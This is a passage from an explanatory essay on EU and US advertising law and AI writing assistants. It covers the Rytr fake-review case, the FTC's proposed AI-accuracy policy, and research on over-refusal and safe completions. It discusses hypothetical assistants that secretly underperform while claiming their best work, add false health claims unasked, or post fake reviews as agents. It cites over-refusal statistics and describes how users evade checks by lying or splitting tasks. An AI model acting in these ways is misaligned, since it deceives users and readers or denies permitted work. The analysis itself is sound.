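Under Articles 8 and 9, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A practice can be aggressive without stating or implying anything false. The FTC's deception test doesn't cover such pressure, so the agency would have to rely on the separate ban on unfair practices.

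To identify pressure, a court considers the timing, location, nature and persistence of the practice, and any threatening or abusive language. It also considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, put up unreasonable barriers to canceling or switching, or threatened action that the law doesn't allow.

Several of these factors apply to the message that tells insomniacs at three in the morning that they are failing their children. The seller chose the hour deliberately and knows that the reader has insomnia. But undue influence means exploiting "a position of power" over the consumer, and it isn't clear that a stranger selling capsules has one. A clinic that sent the same message to its own patients would have a much weaker defence. A single advertisement to the public probably isn't harassment, though a series of fifty might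 be.

### The general clause

A practice that is neither on the list nor misleading or aggressive can still be unfair under Article 5 if it meets two conditions. First, it must fall below professional diligence, the standard of skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field. Second, it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behavior, or be likely to. A practice materially distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

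The clause lets courts respond to tactics that legislators didn't foresee. It gives a copywriter less guidance than the earlier articles, because applying it requires knowing what honest traders in a particular industry normally do. Persuasion alone is not unfair under the clause. The European Parliament and Council expressly left room for accepted marketing practices, such as product placement and incentives, that influence consumers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision.

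### The average consumer

The UCPD's preamble says that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". National courts have to use their own judgment to determine how that consumer would typically react, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. The same slogan could therefore mislead the average consumer in one country but not in another.

American law protects a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a false impression among 15% of readers can make a claim deceptive. A European judge imagines a single typical reader and could decide that this reader would notice the clinical-trial line never mentions an actual trial. Another judge could decide the opposite, also without seeing a survey. The European standard may therefore protect fewer people in borderline cases, and its outcomes are no easier to predict.

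Legal scholars have increasingly criticized this imagined reader as too rational. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe the objection that a model of an informed, rational decision-maker ignores the power companies gain by designing the digital environments where people make choices. The Court of Justice addressed the criticism in November 2024.

Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, considered this an aggressive commercial practice. The concern was that customers who saw the two products presented together would assume that they belonged together. The case reached Italy's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the concept of the average consumer should reflect what behavioral economists have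 learned about cognitive biases. The Court of Justice called the practice "framing", although *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) points out that the term normally refers to a cognitive bias.

According to IPPT's summary of the judgment, *CJEU* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the average consumer can be reasonably well-informed and still have biases that impair their decisions, but that a mere risk of bias doesn't prove that a practice materially distorts behavior. The Court requires proof that, in the particular situation, the practice could affect a reasonably attentive person's consent enough to change their behavior substantially (quoted in RDMF's *Sinopsis 9 de diciembre*, 2024).

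Offering the loan and the insurance together was therefore not automatically aggressive or unfair, even without a cooling-off period. If an authority finds such a practice unfair, it may order the lender to leave a reasonable interval between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work just as well.

Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a "cautious update". GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, expects closer scrutiny of modern marketing but doesn't consider the judgment a revolution either. The judgment is a reason not to treat every psychological technique an assistant might use as forbidden. For example, describing a cost as "less than the price of a coffee a night" makes it feel smaller, but if the arithmetic is right, the framing alone doesn't make the statement unlawful.

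### Readers who are easier to mislead

If a seller directs a practice at a particular group, the court takes the average consumer to be the average member of that group, rather than of the general public, and asks how that person would react. For example, an advertisement on a forum for people with chronic insomnia has to be fair to those people, who may want to believe in a remedy more than other readers do.

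Article 5 also covers groups that the seller didn't aim at. If a practice is likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the seller could reasonably have foreseen this, the court judges the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. Sellers may still use ordinary exaggeration and statements that nobody is meant to take literally, which is roughly the American rule on puffery.

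The rule doesn't protect every gullible individual. In *Compass Banca*, the Court indicated that a practice would not be banned if it misled only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, found this passage reassuring. It is hard to reconcile with the word "credulity" in Article 5, unless the difference is that Article 5 requires an identifiable group. A seller can't be expected to foresee one unusually trusting reader, but a seller who markets miracle cures should expect desperate patients to be among the audience.

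### A recent case against Shein

In July 2025, France's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, announced that the company responsible for the fashion retailer Shein's sales had accepted a €40 million fine for misleading commercial practices. Investigators had compared the discounts on Shein's French website with earlier prices. They found no reduction in 57% of the offers they checked, a smaller reduction than advertised in 19%, and a price increase in 11%. The company also could not support its environmental claims, including one about cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 25%.

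A filter would not flag any of the words in a crossed-out price such as "Was €50, now €25". Whether the offer is deceptive depends on the shop's price history. An assistant writing the line can't check that history unless the seller shares it, and it has the same difficulty with clinical trials.

### Changes to the law

EU legislators amended the UCPD in 2024 to combat greenwashing, the practice of making products or companies seem better for the environment than they are. The new rules have applied since September 27, 2026, through each country's national law. The directive now defines a generic environmental claim as one made in words, outside a sustainability label, and not specified clearly and prominently on the same medium. Annex I bans such claims unless the seller can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance relevant to the claim. It also bans claims that a product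 is climate neutral if they rely on offsetting emissions elsewhere.

This ban is about as close as Annex I comes to a list of words, since phrases such as "eco-friendly" and "green" are typical generic claims. But a seller can't avoid it by using a synonym, because "Kind to the planet" on the supplement bottle is just as generic as "eco-friendly". "Bottle made from 100% recycled plastic" avoids the ban because it gives the reader a specific fact, which then has to be true.

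A larger reform is at an early stage. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the UCPD and apply directly in all member states. It would carry over the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the contents of Annex I. For this reason, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be a more accurate title.

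EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would change the rule on vulnerable groups to refer to disability instead of infirmity and add serious misfortunes or circumstances that impair a consumer's judgment. Severe sleeplessness might then qualify more easily. A new part of Annex I would also ban specific deceptive designs. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) gives the example of false claims that a product has almost sold out. The ban would therefore cover a false "Only three bottles left", which neither of two existing entries covers.

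The Commission could add further designs to this part of the list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but want it to cover all of Annex I, since sellers also invent new tactics offline. Their suggestion is strong if the list's main weakness is that sellers can change tactics faster than legislators can amend it. The objection is that banning a practice without assessing individual cases is severe, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over how far legislators may delegate the power to add such bans.

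The proposal would also require influencers to label each paid promotion "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". Fixed wording works well for a required disclosure because an influencer who rewords the label fails to comply, whereas people can get around a list of forbidden words by rewording.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border infringements. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on it first. In early December 2026 it was still a proposal, and the UCPD remained the law.

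## Who answers for a message that a writing tool produced

Kraft, POM Wonderful and Shein's sales company all had to answer for messages about products they sold themselves. The supplement seller is likewise liable if it publishes a deceptive advertisement, whether an employee, an agency or an AI assistant wrote it. It is less clear whether the assistant's developer is also liable, because the developer doesn't sell the capsules or publish the advertisement, and usually doesn't know it exists.

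US law sometimes holds suppliers liable for giving others the means to deceive consumers, under a doctrine called means and instrumentalities. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, which sold shops clothing falsely labeled as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shopkeepers knew the truth. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had supplied the means of defrauding the shops' customers. In September 2024, the FTC used this doctrine against Rytr, a company whose AI tool wrote product reviews.

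### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing service with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and search advertisements. One, offered since April 2021, was "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a few keywords, and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited drafts.

The drafts contained details that the user had not supplied. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, when one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr's software returned a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of a roofing company, and the draft's narrator was a roofer who had used the company for over two years. The FTC alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them, and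 that many of the invented details would mislead buyers.

It also reported that, according to Rytr's records, 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews, and 24 had each generated more than 10,000. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month, or more than 1,200 a day. Another generated hundreds for garage door companies in 13 named cities. A third subscriber had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

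The FTC charged Rytr with giving its subscribers the means to deceive and with offering an unfair service. Under US law, a service is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In the FTC's view, the service had little or no legitimate use.

Rytr settled under an order that banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating customer reviews or testimonials. The order did not restrict the company's other writing tools. Three of the five commissioners supported the case, and the order became final in December 2024.

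### The two dissents

Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against it. Ferguson objected mainly that Rytr had made no misleading statement and that its tool had both lawful and unlawful uses. He wrote that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, word processors and billboards would also be breaking the law. He compared the case to *Sony*, in which the Supreme Court held that selling video recorders did not violate copyright law merely because some people used them to copy broadcasts illegally.

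Ferguson accepted that a supplier of such a tool can be liable, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool to deceive. The FTC had recently proposed the same limit in a rule on impersonation. Its first proposal would have punished anyone who supplied the means to impersonate a business or a government agency. Commenters warned that this would cover unwitting suppliers, so the FTC removed the provision and proposed a version that required knowledge or reason to know.

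Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the difference between a draft and a published review. The FTC had not identified any Rytr draft that anyone had posted. Users could compare and correct the drafts, and Holyoak argued that even a wrong detail might help. A dog owner who reads a draft saying that a shampoo reduced shedding may remember that their own dog now sheds more, and say so in the review.

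This fairly describes how a careful customer might use the tool, but not someone who generates 1,200 handbag reviews a day. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts would probably have been fake if anyone had used them.

### The order that reversed it

Ferguson was the FTC's chairman by the end of 2025. The White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, and on December 22 the FTC voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside. Rytr consented, so no court reviewed the settlement or its reversal.

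In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners recognized at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means to deceive:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use what it supplies to break the law.

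They concluded that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is in a different position under each.

The older cases on deceptive material involve companies that wrote the falsehood themselves, such as a manufacturer that gave shops misleading list prices to show to customers. The commissioners said that the complaint accused only Rytr's customers, not Rytr, of possibly producing such material. This is the least convincing part of the order, since the complaint quoted several reviews that Rytr's software had composed. Unlike a pencil, the software added content, such as a claim about shedding. The best reply is that a draft review has no real reviewer until somebody adopts it, so it isn't yet a false statement about anyone's experience.

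That reply doesn't work for every kind of copy. Suppose the supplement seller asks for something catchy, the assistant adds "clinically proven" without being asked, and the seller publishes it. The claim is false no matter who adopts it, and the seller didn't supply it. In a 1999 case involving Shell Oil, the FTC said the originator of a misleading claim is liable if it passes the claim on with reason to expect that consumers may be deceived. Developers know their models sometimes invent facts. It is unsettled whether this general knowledge is enough, and whether a model's output counts as the developer's own statement. Holyoak thought Rytr's drafts were not Rytr's statements, because the users chose the tone and decided what to post.

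The FTC has treated some products as inherently deceptive. It spent decades pursuing makers of punchboards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries, and it also pursued suppliers of mislabeled art. A general assistant differs from a punchboard because most of its uses are lawful. Under the 2025 order, even a specialized review tool doesn't count as inherently deceptive if it has a genuine use for consumers. A service that sold only reviews from invented customers might count.

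**Knowledge.** In *Waltham Watch*, a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company, learned that the company was using it to mislead buyers about who had made the clocks, and did nothing. A developer would be in a similar position if its investigators found an account producing fake reviews for publication and the developer left the account running.

The case is harder when a seller tells the software that Dana, the satisfied nurse, doesn't exist and that the review will be posted as a real customer's. The software has processed the admission, but no employee has read it. The commissioners said that a supplier must have "actual or constructive knowledge", and constructive knowledge means what a company ought to have known. None of the cases they cited involved information that only a machine had handled. If a court decided that only human knowledge counts, developers would have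 a reason to avoid looking too closely at what their users do.

### Was the complaint or the reversal right?

The complaint makes most sense as a practical response to fake reviews. Shoppers can't tell them from real ones, and honest businesses lose sales to those that post them. Finding thousands of anonymous posters is slow, but one company supplied all of these drafts and had records of who was generating them. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to approve the settlement because people were likely to use the tool to mass-produce misleading reviews. The advertising watchdog TINA.org also supported the FTC's efforts, but accepted in *The Growing AI Conundrum* that the dissenters' points deserved consideration.

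The reversal is stronger on the facts the FTC alleged. Many people find it hard to write a review, and a tool that turns their notes into a readable paragraph helps them and their readers. The ban would have stopped Rytr from offering even an honest version of that tool. The FTC also never alleged that Rytr knew what its heaviest users were doing with the drafts, though, judging by the figures, it could have tried to allege this. A complaint based on the handbag account and the business reviewing itself would have been much closer to *Waltham Watch*. A narrower order could then have limited the number of reviews per product, or required users to describe their own experience before the software wrote anything.

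The commissioners gave a political reason as well as a legal one. They found that the order burdened AI innovation, contrary to the administration's policy. A later FTC with different priorities could read the same precedents more broadly.

### Fake reviews and people who act for a seller

The reversal did not protect businesses that publish fake reviews. About five weeks before the Rytr complaint, the FTC had issued a rule on such reviews. MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* notes that the rule bans businesses from buying them, including ones generated by AI. The rule also forbids businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. A business that buys or publishes someone else's fake review is liable if it knew or should have known that the review was fake. Courts can impose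 civil penalties for knowing violations.

The rule binds businesses, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary customer who exaggerates in their own review. It clearly applies to the supplement seller who posts Dana's story. The words "write, create or sell", read literally, might also cover a company whose software composes the story for a fee. The FTC didn't test that reading in the Rytr case, which it brought under Section 5 alone. It has since insisted on knowledge, which makes a broad reading less likely for now.

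In the EU, the UCPD's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on a trader's behalf, so an agency that runs the supplement campaign can be liable alongside the seller. The assistant can't be liable, because a trader has to be a natural or legal person. Its developer is such a person, but it is doubtful that selling someone a general writing tool amounts to acting on their behalf. A service that chose the audience, wrote the advertisements and placed them itself would be much closer to an agency. In either case, the seller remains liable for work it delegates, and Annex I specifically bans commissioning false reviews.

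### What a developer tells its own users

A developer also advertises its own assistant, and the seller is one of its customers. The policy statement that Sayyed criticizes, which the FTC proposed in July 2026, concerns what those customers are entitled to expect. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how the ban on deception applies to state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The main target was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

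The FTC argues that developers have represented in their marketing, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to give users the best output they can within technical and resource limits, and that users rely on this. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC cited one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept outputs without further checking. If a company secretly steers its system toward some other objective, users have a false belief about what they are getting, and the company has probably deceived them. The FTC's example is a model trained to distort factual answers in order to correct what its developer regards as historical injustices.

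When a model invents a fact because of its technical limits, that doesn't break the law under this theory, but a company might break it by understating how often this happens. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks don't raise concerns either.

A company can avoid the problem by telling users what its system prioritizes. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls for disclosures that make clear the company is putting other objectives ahead of those users requested or would otherwise expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough, and that a single notice may also fail if later marketing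 restores the impression that the system simply gives the best answer. This is the same net impression test that Kraft's footnote about calcium failed. Complying with a state law would not excuse deception, and the FTC suggests that federal law may override a state law that requires it.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics doubt that a model has a neutral output for a company to steer away from. Developers shape a model's answers throughout training, and a helpful answer has to balance accuracy against safety, relevance and length. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) therefore argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means. The criticism is strongest for open-ended requests. For example, a request to write an advertisement for a melatonin capsule has no single accurate answer, although a question about how much melatonin the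 capsule contains may have one.

The free-speech objection is that the government would be judging the viewpoint of what a chatbot writes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). In joint comments to the FTC, EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future also questioned the agency's authority and warned that it could pressure companies informally, without bringing a case. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Fentonmiller complains that the FTC ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting video games and the editorial choices of online platforms, and didn't identify one deceived consumer.

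Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That would be a good answer if a company advertised its assistant as neutral and secretly trained it to favor one party. It is weaker where the only "statement" is an expectation that the FTC attributes to users. Sayyed objects that the FTC would presume materiality across a whole industry, and here it would also be presuming that the claim exists.

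The privacy group EPIC (2026) rejects the idea that a company might deceive people by obeying a state AI law. Such a law could often coexist with the FTC's theory, since a company could obey the law and tell users that it does. But Arnold & Porter note that it's unclear whether a general notice that a system follows anti-discrimination law would satisfy the FTC.

Ferguson's position has also changed. In 2024, he warned that holding Rytr liable for "a product that helps people speak" endangered free expression, and argued that ignorance about AI was a reason for restraint. The two positions are compatible, since the Rytr case concerned what its customers might tell other people, while the 2026 proposal concerns what developers tell their customers. But a rule about steering would affect what assistants write at least as much as the Rytr order did.

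The FTC doesn't appear to have finalized its proposed statement by early December 2026. The comment period closed on July 31, and the official record still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August. Even a final statement would only describe how the agency reads existing law, and courts could disagree.

### Copy that an assistant quietly weakens

The FTC wrote its proposal with ideology in mind, but its reasoning covers any undisclosed objective that users wouldn't expect. Suppose the seller asks for the most persuasive honest advertisement. The assistant has learned to be wary of health products, so it deliberately writes a flat paragraph and presents it as its best work. The seller pays for the service, may run the advertisement, and can't know that the assistant could have written a better one. On the FTC's theory, the developer may have deceived the seller, even if it meant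 to protect the seller's customers.

An open refusal doesn't create this problem. It may be unwarranted and may annoy the seller, but the seller knows what happened and can go elsewhere. The same is true if the assistant writes strong copy but leaves out the clinical-trial line and explains that readers would take it to mean trials had taken place. A short note like this next to the draft is probably a better disclosure than anything in the terms of service, because the seller sees it while reading the draft.

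It is less clear whether a tool should remove an unlawful claim without comment. Spencer Fane's account suggests that the FTC has no objection to blocking illegal content, but a seller who doesn't know about the change may put the claim back. Anthropic's constitution points toward telling the seller. Under it, Claude should make clear when it isn't fully helping with a task, and not imply that a worse answer is the best it can do, though it doesn't have to give its reasons.

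### When the assistant also publishes

Both Rytr dissents relied on a person reading the draft and deciding whether to post it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can post a draft that no person has read. A seller might tell an agent to "improve our ratings" and later find that it has written and posted 50 reviews.

Ferguson addressed liability for AI agents at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson saw no need for new laws yet and objected to language that treats agents as people, because companies could use it to avoid responsibility for outcomes they caused. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson also stressed audit trails, which record what an agent did and on whose instructions.

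This means the seller can't use "the agent did it" as a defense, which fits the rule that the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to get an order against a deceptive advertisement. The implications for the developer are less clear. The person who "tells a tool to do something" is the seller, but the seller asked for better ratings, not fakes. If the agent chose to deceive because of how the developer had trained it, the comparison with an obedient tool fails. The agent's logs would at least record who had asked for what, and they could also provide the evidence of knowledge that the FTC lacked in Rytr's case.

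### Liability and the choice of what to write

Courts and regulators worry that holding toolmakers liable would punish companies for what strangers do, discourage useful inventions and restrict speech. These are good reasons not to fine a developer whenever a customer misuses a draft, but they have little to do with the reader. Limiting the developer's liability doesn't make Dana's review any less misleading to someone who can't sleep and is deciding whether to spend €19.90.

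A developer can therefore be free of legal responsibility for a text that its assistant still shouldn't have written. When a user types "dog shampoo" and asks for a review, the assistant can ask what the shampoo did for the dog, even though liability law doesn't require it to.

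## Applying the legal test to a persuasion request

Advertising law applies to finished messages, but an assistant has to respond to a request before any message exists. It can write a draft first, or work out what the draft would contain, and judge that instead of the request. The elements of US law then become steps:

1. Draft the message, or imagine it in enough detail to judge it.
2. List the claims it conveys, including those that readers would infer.
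3. Identify who will read it.
4. Compare each claim with the known facts and with the seller's evidence.
5. If a claim would leave a false impression, decide whether the impression is likely to affect what readers choose or do.
6. Choose a response.

At the last step, the assistant can do more than comply or refuse. If the draft leaves no material false impression, the assistant hands it over. If a claim is true but incomplete, the assistant adds the missing fact beside the claim. If a claim depends on something only the seller knows, the assistant asks for the evidence. If the seller wants the false impression itself, the assistant can offer the strongest truthful version. It declines when removing the falsehood would leave no message, as with a review from a customer who doesn't exist.

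The FTC's Deception Statement lists questions that help with the middle steps: how clear the claim is, how conspicuous any qualification is, how important the missing information is, whether readers could find it elsewhere, and how familiar the public is with the product. An assistant can answer most of them from the draft and general knowledge. For European readers, it would also check the draft against the UCPD's banned practices and imagine the average consumer at step 3.

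### A trial of 40 people

Suppose the supplement seller has now run a trial (all figures here are invented). Forty people who slept badly took the capsules for four weeks, and their average time to fall asleep dropped from 38 minutes to 26. The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether the capsules work. People tend to join a sleep trial when they are sleeping unusually badly, so some of them would have improved anyway, and others may have slept better because they expected to.

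The seller describes the trial accurately to the assistant and asks for an advertisement in one of four ways:

- Neutral: "Please write a short ad for our sleep capsules that mentions the trial."
- Urgent: "I need an ad for our capsules in ten minutes and it has to sell. Mention the trial!"
- Alarming: "Write a killer ad for our sleep capsules and use the trial."
- Polite: "Would you kindly mention the trial so that readers feel the capsules are proven, without our quite saying so?"

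The assistant considers three drafts:

- Draft A: "Bedtime has never had a better friend."
- Draft B: "Clinically tested. Users fell asleep 12 minutes faster."
- Draft C: "In our first small trial, 40 people fell asleep 12 minutes faster on average after four weeks. We had no comparison group, so we don't know yet whether the capsules made the difference."

Draft A is puffery, and nobody will take it as a statement of fact. On a bottle of sleep capsules, it still implies that the contents have something to do with sleep, so the seller needs some basis for selling them as a sleep aid. The draft also leaves out the trial, which the seller asked the assistant to mention. Kraft predicted that advertisers would resort to this sort of copy if they couldn't tell which factual claims were safe.

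Draft B fails the legal test even though every word of it is true. A reader who sees "clinically tested" next to a result will probably infer that the trial showed the capsules caused it, which the trial can't show. The readers have insomnia, so they have reason to hope the capsules work. The claim is presumably material because it is about health.

Draft C gives the same result with the limitation next to it, in the same size of type. The commissioners found POM Wonderful's advertisements deceptive despite their cautious adjectives, but indicated that a plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed that finding. Draft C contains such a statement, but it could still fail the test because the 12-minute figure comes first and some readers will remember only that.

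The seller could find out with a copy test. Suppose 600 people with insomnia are divided at random into three groups of 200. One group reads draft B, another reads draft C, and a control group reads the same web page without any mention of the trial. The researchers then ask everyone what the page told them about the capsules and count the people who answer that the capsules are proven to work. The share is 34% for draft B, 14% for draft C and 10% for the control group. The effect of each draft is its difference from the control group:

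Draft B: 34% − 10% = 24 percentage points

Draft C: 14% − 10% = 4 percentage points

With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for draft B and 6 for draft C. Draft B therefore misleads between 16% and 32% of readers, more than the 10% to 15% that troubled the court in the Firestone case. Draft C's effect could be zero or as large as 10 points. A cautious seller would test draft C on more people, or put the limitation before the result.

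An assistant can't survey 600 people before answering. It has to predict what they would say, and its predictions may be wrong.

### What each method would decide

Suppose a developer uses a filter that blocks any request containing "killer", "trick" or "fake". The table compares the filter's decisions with the results of the legal test.

| Request | Word filter | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Allow | Write draft C |
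| Urgent | Allow | Write draft C |
| Alarming | Refuse | Write draft C |
| Polite | Allow | Decline to imply proof, offer draft C |

The filter misjudges the alarming and polite requests, and it can also fail on the neutral one. A sycophantic assistant may write draft B unasked, because "clinically tested" is a common phrase in supplement advertising. The filter can't catch this because it runs before the draft is written, but an assistant that judges its own draft might.

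The developer could add "without our quite saying so" to the list. The next seller would write "keep it subtle".

### The robustness argument

The word filter's verdict depends only on the request, while the legal test's verdict depends on the message, the facts and the audience. If two wordings of a request lead to the same message for the same audience, with the same facts, the legal test must give the same verdict on both, but the filter can give different ones.

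This is true by definition, so the argument is useful only to the extent that its condition is realistic. The neutral, urgent and alarming requests meet the condition if the assistant answers all three with draft C. The polite request doesn't meet it, because it is for a different message, which justifies a different answer.

In practice, an assistant has no direct access to y, c and a. It writes the message in response to the request, and it learns most of what it knows about the facts and the audience from what the user types. The verdict it reaches is closer to:

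L(y(r), ĉ(r), â(r))

The hats mark estimates. Wording can influence the result through all three terms. For example, the urgent request might lead the model to write pushier copy. The assistant can limit this by writing the draft first and then judging it.

The request is still useful as evidence because the polite seller has said what impression the advertisement should leave, which helps the assistant predict how readers will understand it. The assistant would reach the same conclusion if the seller had stated the same aim in rougher language.

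In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between how risky a request sounds and how much harm fulfilling it would cause. A model that relies on how a request sounds will refuse harmless requests that sound alarming and answer harmful ones that sound mild. To test this, they wrote 600 requests, each with a background sentence that set the tone and a question that determined the harm.

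All 12 open models tested had trouble when a request's tone didn't match its harmfulness. Llama 3 8B refused 65% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and answered 18% of the harmful ones that sounded mild. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 showed the opposite pattern, refusing 9% of those harmless requests and answering 84% of the harmful ones.

Telling a model to think about consequences helped only partly. When Wu and colleagues gave a small Qwen model harmful requests phrased persuasively, it complied with 73% of them. A general safety instruction reduced this to 35%, and an instruction to consider consequences reduced it to 27%. But the second instruction also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 66% to 50%. Training the model on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences worked better. It then answered 71% of the harmless requests and 35%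 of the persuasively phrased harmful ones.

These results suggest that models can learn to give less weight to tone. They are weaker evidence about advertising, because harm in this experiment depends on the question, not on outside facts or who will read the answer.

### How a user can defeat the test

A user who lies about the facts can get a deceptive message past the legal test. Suppose the seller tells the assistant that the trial had 400 participants and a placebo group. "In a placebo-controlled trial, users fell asleep 12 minutes faster" would then match everything the assistant knows, and the assistant would write it. The assistant's reasoning is sound, but ĉ is wrong because the seller gave it false information. The assistant can ask for the trial report and may notice if it has no placebo results, but it can't detect a competent forgery.

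A false account of the audience or purpose has the same effect. A seller who wants Dana's invented review can say it is for training staff to spot fakes, then post it. Refusing everyone who gives this explanation would penalize real trainers. The assistant could instead write the review about a fictional brand and mark it as a training example. Real trainers would lose little, but a dishonest seller could undo both changes in a minute. The precaution therefore mainly deters people who aren't very determined.

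Splitting the task is harder to deal with because each part can be honest. The seller might ask for a one-sentence summary of the trial result, then for a paragraph on how scientists use placebo groups to test medicines, and finally for the heading "The science behind better sleep". All three texts could be accurate, but together on a web page they would suggest that the capsules had passed a placebo-controlled trial. So y₁, y₂ and y₃ can each pass L even though the combined message fails it. The FTC judges the whole advertisement, but an assistant may see only parts of it. The assistant can consider how the parts fit together if the requests come in one conversation, but not if they come in separate conversations or go to different assistants.

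Even with these failures, the legal test is harder to evade than a word filter. A seller can get around the filter with a synonym, without lying, but getting around the legal test requires making a false statement of fact or planning how to split the work into pieces. Some people who would happily rephrase a request would probably hesitate to invent a placebo group.

### OpenAI's safe completions

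In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method that also shifts attention from the request to the output. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI had trained its o3 model to either comply or refuse. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

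The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and OpenAI's safety policy for that topic, reasons about the policy, and answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. The new model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

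The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. The score is a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score measures how well the answer complies with the policy, and minor violations lower it less than severe ones. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative.

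Invented scores for the supplement advertisement illustrate this. If the policy banned misleading health claims, draft B might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. Draft C might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.8. Training would push the model toward draft C and teach it that refusing is better than deceiving but much worse than writing an honest advertisement.

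Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for ambiguous requests and 10 for malicious ones. But it was also a stronger model in other ways, so safety training may not explain the whole difference. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Safe answers to malicious requests became more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale, mainly because they offered warnings and alternatives.

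Human reviewers reached similar conclusions without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%. The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On a set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

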